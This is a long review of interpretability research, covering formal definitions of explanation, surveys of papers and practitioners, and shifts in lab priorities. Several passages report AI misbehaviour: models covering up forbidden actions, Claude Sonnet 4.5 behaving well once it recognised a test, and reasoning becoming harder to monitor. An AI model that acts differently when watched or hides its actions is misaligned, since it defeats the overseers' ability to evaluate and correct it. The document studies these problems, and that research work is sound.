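*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) followed in June with a programme for building methods. This version has three symmetries. Any change that raises a concept for the person must raise it for the model, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a form the person can handle. The researchers turn each symmetry into a constraint, then either penalise violations during training or build the constraint into the architecture.

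They tested the approach on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 labelled concepts. A model that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second pathway that can use any information, closed most of the gap. In their own design, the residual can't interfere with how the concept pathway learns. Switching on a group of concepts in this design more than doubled the probability of related words.

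The experiment doesn't support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The concept pathway can be extracted and satisfies the symmetries, but by itself it predicts text about as badly as the model without a residual. The accuracy comes from a pathway that nobody has interpreted, and when that pathway is on, the output no longer depends only on the concepts.

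Gauderis and colleagues object that the symmetries suit models designed to be interpretable and are hard to apply to existing black boxes, which need not satisfy them. A comparison table in *The Standard Interpretable Model* illustrates the problem. Every mechanistic method in it, including circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, fails the second and third symmetries. They fail because the criterion is whether a method forces a model to have these properties, and a method that only studies a finished model can't do that. Since this applies to all of them, the result doesn't help anyone choose between them.

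For existing models, the symmetries are more useful as measurements. Barbiero and colleagues tested how far the predictions of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, depend on the same information as its written reasoning. Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that the second symmetry holds and 1 is the worst possible violation. Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts, scored below 0.1 using only about 500 of its 33,000 supervised concepts. But the test used Qwen2.5's written text and Steerling-8B's internal variables, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the design.

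## What papers, practitioners and laboratories report doing

The definitions described so far come from a fairly small number of papers, several by the same people. That doesn't show whether most of the field uses them, and a few researchers have tried to measure this by counting.

### Definitions in 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for words like "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. This left 617. They then used Gemini to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

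| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Claims to test faithfulness | 56% |
| Emphasises theory | about 20% |
| Proposes a new way to evaluate explanations | about 17% |
| Formally defines its objective | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

At least 45% of papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining their objective, since at most 11% could have done both. Even in the papers that emphasised theory, the theory was usually about side issues rather than explanation itself.

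Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Gemini answered 20 different questions, so this is about one check per question, which is little evidence of how well it recognises a formal definition. If Gemini was wrong about 12% of papers on that question, the true share could be as low as 1% (if nearly every "yes" was a mistake) or as high as 23% (if every mistake was a definition it missed). The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most papers don't contain a formal definition.

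The count may still understate how much researchers use definitions. A researcher who reports interchange intervention accuracy relies on causal abstraction even if they don't write out its definition. The sample also ends before the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark appeared in 2025, and it excludes work that laboratories publish only on their own websites.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also quote Nauta and colleagues (2023), who found in an earlier review that one in three papers evaluated explanations only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look right. Testing may have become more common since then, but the two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

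### How 34 people chose their methods

For the same paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing the method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research behind it. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

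Their checks varied just as much. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks, 12 used a quantitative measure and 4 ran user studies. Eight either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. "Sanity check" is used loosely here and doesn't necessarily mean the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed.

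The survey had only 34 respondents, so each counts for about three percentage points, and people who find explanations useful were probably more likely to respond. The stated reasons are also hard to separate. SHAP has both a uniqueness theorem and convenient software, and the theorem may have helped make it popular, so someone who chose SHAP for its popularity could have been influenced by the theorem without knowing it. Still, if many people chose methods for their formal properties, more than 10 of the 34 would probably have mentioned rigour.

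### Unstated assumptions

Mechanistic work tries to explain a model's internal workings and often makes causal claims, such as that a circuit produces a behaviour. These claims depend on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out one explanation. For example, when researchers copy a direction from one run to another, one assumption is that the copy doesn't work through a dormant pathway.

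Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state these conditions. They chose ten papers, including those on the two-name circuit in GPT-2, the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC and Alpaca. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that this requires. Three more partly did so. The other two, both about how such tests go wrong, clearly separated the score from the assumptions.

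Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so they don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. Some of the coding seems harsh. They record no test that could have falsified the claims about the two-name circuit, although Wang and colleagues' completeness check could have done so.

A second audit covered 30 papers and had two coders, who again found no dedicated sections. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract is not where such a section would be, so this adds little to the first result. The coders also often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for lucky agreement:

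$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance alone would give about 42% here, so the coders achieved 15 of a possible 58 points, for a kappa of 0.26. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They argue that the disagreement itself shows how unclear papers are about their assumptions. That may be part of it, but coders who could read the whole paper might have agreed more often.

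By the stricter count, all three papers on causal abstraction made the substitution, compared with two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published examples of misleading patching results have made researchers in that area more careful. The numbers are very small, but they fit the pattern in earlier sections, where a concrete counterexample often changed people's habits more than a definition did. They also show that an exact definition doesn't stop a paper from leaving its assumptions unstated.

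Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a related mismatch between claims and evidence. They sort both into three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. Association: a researcher can predict from some activations whether the model will refuse.
2. Intervention: changing those activations makes the model refuse more often on the prompts tested.
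3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, changing the activations would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For instance, a description of an autoencoder unit may predict when the unit is active, which is an association. Researchers then tend to say that the unit represents the described concept, a claim that Joshi and colleagues place at the third level. Similarly, ablating a circuit can show that it affects a behaviour on the test prompts, but not that it is the only part of the model responsible. Joshi and colleagues consider this mismatch between evidence and claims a recurring pattern in the literature.

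### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained why it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues were "disappointed by the amount of progress" in such work, including their own. They also thought that newer models had more interesting behaviour to study, and that most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that act as agents. They now choose a safety goal and a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that measures progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

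The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active units. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what the improvement meant, and asked "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" They turned to tasks instead, and give the metric's weakness as one reason. They don't cite a formal definition as a reason, though one that said how much error an explanation may contain could have answered their question.

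The DeepMind team also mentions self-repair, in which backup components take over, because it makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues had seen this in GPT-2. Two members of the team knew the formal tests for circuits well. Arthur Conmy had built ACDC, and Bilal Chughtai had helped to show how much circuit scores depend on unstated choices. Experience with those tests may have contributed to the team's disappointment, but the team doesn't make that connection in its announcement.

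Some of the proxy tasks resemble older definitions. For example, predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour is close to the counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who wanted to test their understanding of a model might think of the same task.

Anthropic's team described a change in its priorities on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other systems have seriously misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

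Lindsey's reasons include one formal idea, monitorability, though it isn't a definition of explanation. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that worries about monitorability make it more urgent to inspect activations directly. OpenAI could make that comparison only because it had defined monitorability precisely enough to measure it. Anthropic also had evidence from its own models, as Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's measurement was therefore one reason among several, but this is a rare case of a laboratory explicitly connecting its priorities to a measurement of this kind.

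Public statements like these may not be typical. A longtime sceptic of the field commented on the DeepMind post that "most people pivot quietly". Teams that changed course because of a theorem, or for no clear reason, may not have said so.

### What simple baselines exposed

The DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders by predicting what they should be good for. If an autoencoder's units correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them might work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier. It mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team published these negative results in 2025 and cut back its work on autoencoders, though Nanda and colleagues still find them useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. They doubt that they could have reached these conclusions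 with any confidence without the tasks. They are as direct about this as Buck Shlegeris was about causal scrubbing, but they credit comparisons that required no definition of explanation.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, covers steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite it and a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues as evidence that autoencoders are inadequate for steering and do worse than simpler baselines.

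Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

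This result was useful and didn't depend on a deep understanding of the model. But the 8% figure alone doesn't show why the behaviour changed. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty in such work is checking that behaviour changed because the model no longer thought it was in a test, and not as a side effect of the intervention.

Autoencoder units also did worse than ordinary neurons on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does use a formal definition. Researchers didn't need the definition to discover that autoencoders were disappointing, but it helped them locate one of the problems, because a failure at steering or unlearning could come from the units, from how researchers chose them, or from the task itself.

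Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since compared neurons with baselines in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The comparison didn't require deciding whether the neuron for cats and cars responds to one feature or several.

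Anthropic researchers have also built a new method without first defining a faithful explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model, $V$, to describe an activation $h$ in words, and a second, $R$, to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $R(V(h))$. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training objective does not explicitly reward it for being true or readable.

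Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested the descriptions on a practical task, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than the baselines, but a description could help overall and still contain false statements. Tools that turn activations into text didn't help in the prediction tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

### Those who still want the whole mechanism

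The two laboratories don't represent the whole field. *Reverse engineering*, a page from a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering. The people it names include Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey, Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger, who worked on several of the methods most closely tied to formal ideas.

One objection to the pragmatic approach is that it may discourage basic science. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that curiosity often drives important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The first commenter cited only famous successes and left out the curious people who found nothing. But that argument does apply to Nanda and colleagues' advice to limit open-ended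 exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks in their own case, and then look for a task to validate the result.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the baselines. Methods that look inside a model need more resources than methods that only read its text, so if researchers judge both by the same task, what survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The objection is partly right. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded although the researchers understood little about what was happening in the model, and Nanda and colleagues count that in its favour. But they also include tasks that require some understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model.

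Joshi and colleagues, who include Aaron Mueller, offer a less hostile reply. They present causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach, because success on a proxy task doesn't show when the same method will work elsewhere. A researcher may read a concept accurately from a model's activations and still fail to control the model by changing them. An ablation may suppress a behaviour in testing but fail on different prompts. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and would miss strategic deception. They recommend repeatedly checking how a task could diverge from the real goal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance which causal quantity they are measuring and what would make the result carry over.

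Other researchers have continued as before. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published their decomposition of a small language model in 2026, after the DeepMind announcement. They mainly reported how closely the pieces reproduce the model's predictions, the kind of measure Nanda and colleagues want to replace with tasks. But they also used the pieces to edit the model by hand.

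## Why most formal definitions go unused

Most papers on explaining models don't formally define what counts as an explanation. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several reasons, and more than one could be right. Each reason implies something different about which definitions should catch on, so we can compare those implications with which ones did.

### Definitions that cost too much to check

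People can use a definition only if they can check whether a case meets it. For a large network, that check might take longer than anyone would wait, which would give researchers good reason to ignore the definition. The evidence for this comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. For example, a refused loan applicant might ask for the smallest number of changes that would reverse the decision.

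For a linear model, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose a bank adds up points and lends to anyone with at least 10. An applicant with 4 points could gain 5 by paying off a debt, 4 by earning more, 2 by staying longer in a job and 1 by finding a guarantor. Taking the biggest gains first, the applicant reaches 9 points after one change and 13 after two, so two changes are needed. Even with thousands of features, this takes little more than sorting a list.

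In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, and then sorting fails. Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is hard for networks by building a known hard problem, vertex cover, into one. Imagine a town with a central square. Streets join the square to three junctions, and each junction has one more street that leads to a dead end. The council wants a camera at one end or the other of every street. A network can check a plan with seven inputs, one for each place, set to 1 if the place has a camera. For each street, between places $u$ and $v$, it has a neuron

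$$h_{uv} = \max(0,\; 1 - x_u - x_v),$$

which is 1 only if neither end has a camera. The network outputs "covered" if all six of these neurons are 0.

With no cameras, the output is "not covered", and the fewest changes that reverse it is the fewest cameras the town needs. A camera in the square covers three streets, more than a camera anywhere else. But starting there leaves the three streets that lead to dead ends, and each needs its own camera, for a total of four. Cameras at the three junctions alone would cover every street.

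Someone could try all 128 arrangements for this town, but a town with 100 places has about $10^{30}$. Better algorithms skip most of them, but nobody knows one whose running time is guaranteed to grow only as a fixed power of the town's size. A fast method that worked for every network would give us such an algorithm, and would also let us quickly solve every other problem in the class NP. The hardness results therefore assume that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), which nobody has proved.

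| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

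The third question is especially hard for networks because there are many sets to try, and even checking one of them is hard.

Barceló and colleagues turn such results into a definition. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. This partly supports the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than networks, but the comparison between linear models and trees depends on the question. Under a further unproved assumption, a restricted kind of network is also more interpretable with 6 layers than with 36. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the right one.

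Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a model's behaviour as a whole. Surprisingly, the smallest set of features that settles all of a network's decisions is easier to find than the smallest set that guarantees one of them. A model has only one minimal set that settles all its decisions, but a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sets that guarantee it. If a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and an applicant has all 20, any 10 of them guarantee the refusal, so there are 184,756 equally short explanations. Finding one is easy here because the bank's rule only counts warning signs, but there is no such shortcut for a network.

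*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis from input features to circuits. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output on one input is hard, and finding one that does so on every input is harder still. Neither keeping the network shallow nor accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest makes the search easier.

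Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem, which is to find a working circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, and the last one removed is that neuron. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons. They say that the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, which also removes one component at a time, is well suited to this easier problem. They think this helps explain why its circuits are sometimes unfaithful or larger than necessary.

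All these results concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis of what makes models hard to interpret in practice. The search for a circuit on one input, though hard in theory, can be translated into a logic problem for SAT solvers, programs that often work reasonably well. Other checks are feasible when one quantity is small. The completeness test for GPT-2's two-name circuit covers every subset of 26 attention heads, about 67 million in all, but a circuit of ten heads would have only 1,024. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a similar check remains feasible in large networks if the group of neurons tested is small. They accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the hard problems easy, but think the evidence so far is against it.

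Long computing times have clearly limited the use of some definitions, such as the verified guarantees for circuits. Hadad and colleagues, who developed those guarantees, cite the complexity results, so those results have reached people who design methods. But computing time doesn't explain why most definitions go unused. Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the model's value on more than a million combinations of features, and SHAP became popular anyway because software can estimate them from a sample. Researchers can also define "explanation" in a paper without computing anything.

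### Definitions that are too easy to satisfy

A definition is also of little use if nearly every explanation satisfies it, bad ones as easily as good ones. Causal abstraction with unrestricted alignment maps is the clearest case, since a theorem guarantees that for any algorithm that does the task, some map will fit it. Uninformative labels can also satisfy the basic agreement condition in compositional interpretability.

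Adolfi and colleagues describe a more ordinary way for bad explanations to be accepted. Researchers usually test a circuit on a limited set of inputs, but often want to know how it behaves on all possible inputs. Finding a circuit that is faithful on all inputs is harder, and a search that can handle only the limited set may keep finding circuits that look faithful on the test data but fail elsewhere. They think this difference in difficulty partly explains such "interpretability illusions".

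Researchers haven't favored strict definitions over loose ones, which suggests that permissiveness didn't put them off. A benchmark and a competition use interchange intervention accuracy despite the theorem. Causal scrubbing is much stricter, but few researchers adopted it, partly because it made explanations look bad. Researchers who need a publishable result may even prefer a lenient test.

Researchers have also repaired tests that were too easy to pass, for example by adjusting simulation scores for explanations that leak the model's answer and by adding random networks as a baseline. An easy test is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't explain why most papers have no definition at all.

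### Different people need different explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people why they wanted explanations, and people could give more than one reason. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, but only 3 mentioned complying with regulations. If a good explanation depends on who needs it and why, no single definition will suit everyone, and any particular definition won't fit most people's purposes.

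In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property formally defines them. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. For example, a bank could test for one kind of discrimination without interpreting the model, by comparing its decisions on applicants who differ only in sex.

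According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan also argues that explaining what caused an output doesn't necessarily justify it. When we ask someone for their reasons, we don't want a description of which neurons fired.

Erasmus and colleagues agree that people differ, but say the difference is in how well they understand an explanation. They argue that a correct account of how a network produced an output is still an explanation, however complicated it becomes. Complexity makes the account harder to understand, to a degree that depends partly on the reader, so an account that satisfies the engineer who built a medical system may not help a radiologist. On this view, a formal definition could settle whether something explains a network, but not whether a particular person will understand it.

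Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded by Krishnan's claim that there are other solutions, but they don't think it follows that we should stop trying to define interpretability. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's own statement that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

A more useful reply to the argument from purpose is that a definition can specify its purpose. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, accept that people ask different questions and disagree about how much accuracy or simplicity matters. But they say that whether someone has properly addressed a particular aspect of interpretability is a matter of fact. They also suggest that interpretability might be like money, worth having because it helps with many different ends.

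Bassan and colleagues, for example, call a feature globally redundant if it plays no part in any minimal explanation of any decision, which means changing it alone never changes the output. They note that protected features such as gender should be redundant. The definition provides an exact test for this one purpose. It wouldn't catch a model that relied on another feature closely associated with gender, but a different definition could.

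Researchers who want a definition that suits their purpose still have to find out what the existing ones measure. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They sorted the formulas by what they measure and described the trade-offs, so that people could choose one for their task.

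The variety of purposes explains why no definition became universal, but not why a paper about debugging fails to define a good explanation for debugging. A field can have many formal definitions without a universal one, as fairness research does. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76% of the papers they surveyed demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect, so the problem isn't simply that researchers have no use in mind. But mentioning a use is much easier than working out what an explanation would have to do to serve it. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the survey, had worried in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the field had strayed from the needs of real problems.

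### Definitions that come too early

In machine learning, methods often come before theory. Researchers discovered architectures and training algorithms that worked, and they still can't fully explain why. Interpretability may develop the same way. Many of its current methods are misleading or broken, so definitions based on them could preserve their mistakes, and researchers might do better to discard the bad methods and try new ones.

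The history offers some support for this. Geiger and colleagues were already using interchange interventions when they adopted the formal definition that now justifies the technique. The Pattern method predates the statistical association property it satisfies, and LIME predates the theorem that gave it better weights.

Other fields weren't ready to supply a definition either. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017, citing work from psychology, that researchers were only beginning to address what counts as an explanation. They proposed deriving working definitions from data. Beisbart and Räz say philosophers of science have mostly tried to account for explanations that already existed, though they think philosophers now have a chance to influence interpretability research as it happens.

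Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison with deep learning, where researchers could tell they were making progress without a theory because predictions improved and benchmarks converged. They argue that research on explanations lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress", so developing more methods is likely to add to the confusion. They would also accept as foundations a framework that sets rigorous goals and ways to evaluate them, not just theorems about existing methods.

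Google DeepMind's team had this problem with its autoencoder scores, but it got a more useful signal from practical tasks, without first defining "explanation". Researchers in a young field need some way to find out when they are wrong, but a formal definition is only one option.

The reply is therefore strongest for explanations meant to help people such as doctors or loan applicants, where it is hard to tell whether a new method is an improvement. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism is mainly about methods presented as useful to such people, not about research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

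### Rewards for new methods

Researchers need to publish, so if conferences prefer new methods and users prefer popular tools that are easy to install, few people gain much by working on definitions. The surveys fit this account, since most of the papers propose a new method and more respondents chose their tools for convenience or popularity than for rigour. Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar broad trends at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language conference. They also suggest, from anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive.

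None of this shows that rewards are the cause. The survey covers only published papers, and we can't tell whether reviewers favour new methods without knowing what they rejected. A paper can also propose a method and state a definition, as the paper on integrated gradients did.

The practitioners' complaints suggest some demand for convenient definitions. Besides those who didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 13 of the 34 had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and nine were unsure how to set a method's parameters. A theorem alone wouldn't help most of them, but a program that returned a meaningful score might.

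### A cheap score and working code

Perhaps people adopt a definition when it comes with working code and a score that takes little compute. The table compares some definitions and conditions on this point.

| Definition or condition | What it takes to check | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps should depend on the weights | Randomise the weights and redraw the map | Several other groups |
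| A description should predict when a unit is active | Ask a language model yes-or-no questions | Routine for autoencoders |
| Interventions on a network should match an algorithm | Swap activations and rerun the model | A public benchmark and a competition |
| Swaps that a hypothesis allows should preserve performance | Custom code and a lot of compute | Few people directly |
| A circuit should match the network throughout a region | Verification software | Researchers studying small networks |
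| An explanation should be short in terms its reader knows | No known way to measure the reader's part | No experiments yet |

This pattern fits the hypothesis, but these definitions differ in many ways besides how much work they take to apply. A better test is whether researchers use the same idea more once it becomes easier to apply. Forward simulation became easier when language models replaced human observers, and researchers then ran it on a far larger scale. Similarly, other researchers took up ACDC, which automates a very simple version of causal scrubbing. But interest in language models was growing quickly in those years, so the reduced effort can't explain all of the increase in use.

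Some cases don't fit this explanation. Other researchers adopted remove-and-retrain even though it meant training many new models. The description-length formula for autoencoders needs only three numbers, but much of the work extending it came from a group that included some of the original researchers. Causal scrubbing contributed to Redwood Research's decision to leave the field, so a definition can influence decisions without being widely used.

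The complexity-based definition is another exception. It has no score to compute and no software to install, but Bassan and colleagues and Adolfi and colleagues both built on it, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies complexity theory to models that combine several smaller ones. These researchers wanted theorems to prove, and the definition provided them. The axioms for integrated gradients had no score either, but they spread along with a method that people could run.

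Definitions seem to catch on when they give a particular group of researchers something they can readily do, which for most of the field means running code. A score that is easy to compute is only one example. The causation may partly run the other way, since people are more likely to write good software for an idea that is already popular.

Convenience also has a drawback, because researchers can use the score without adopting the definition. They can report how well a description predicts a unit's activity without saying what would make that description a good explanation.
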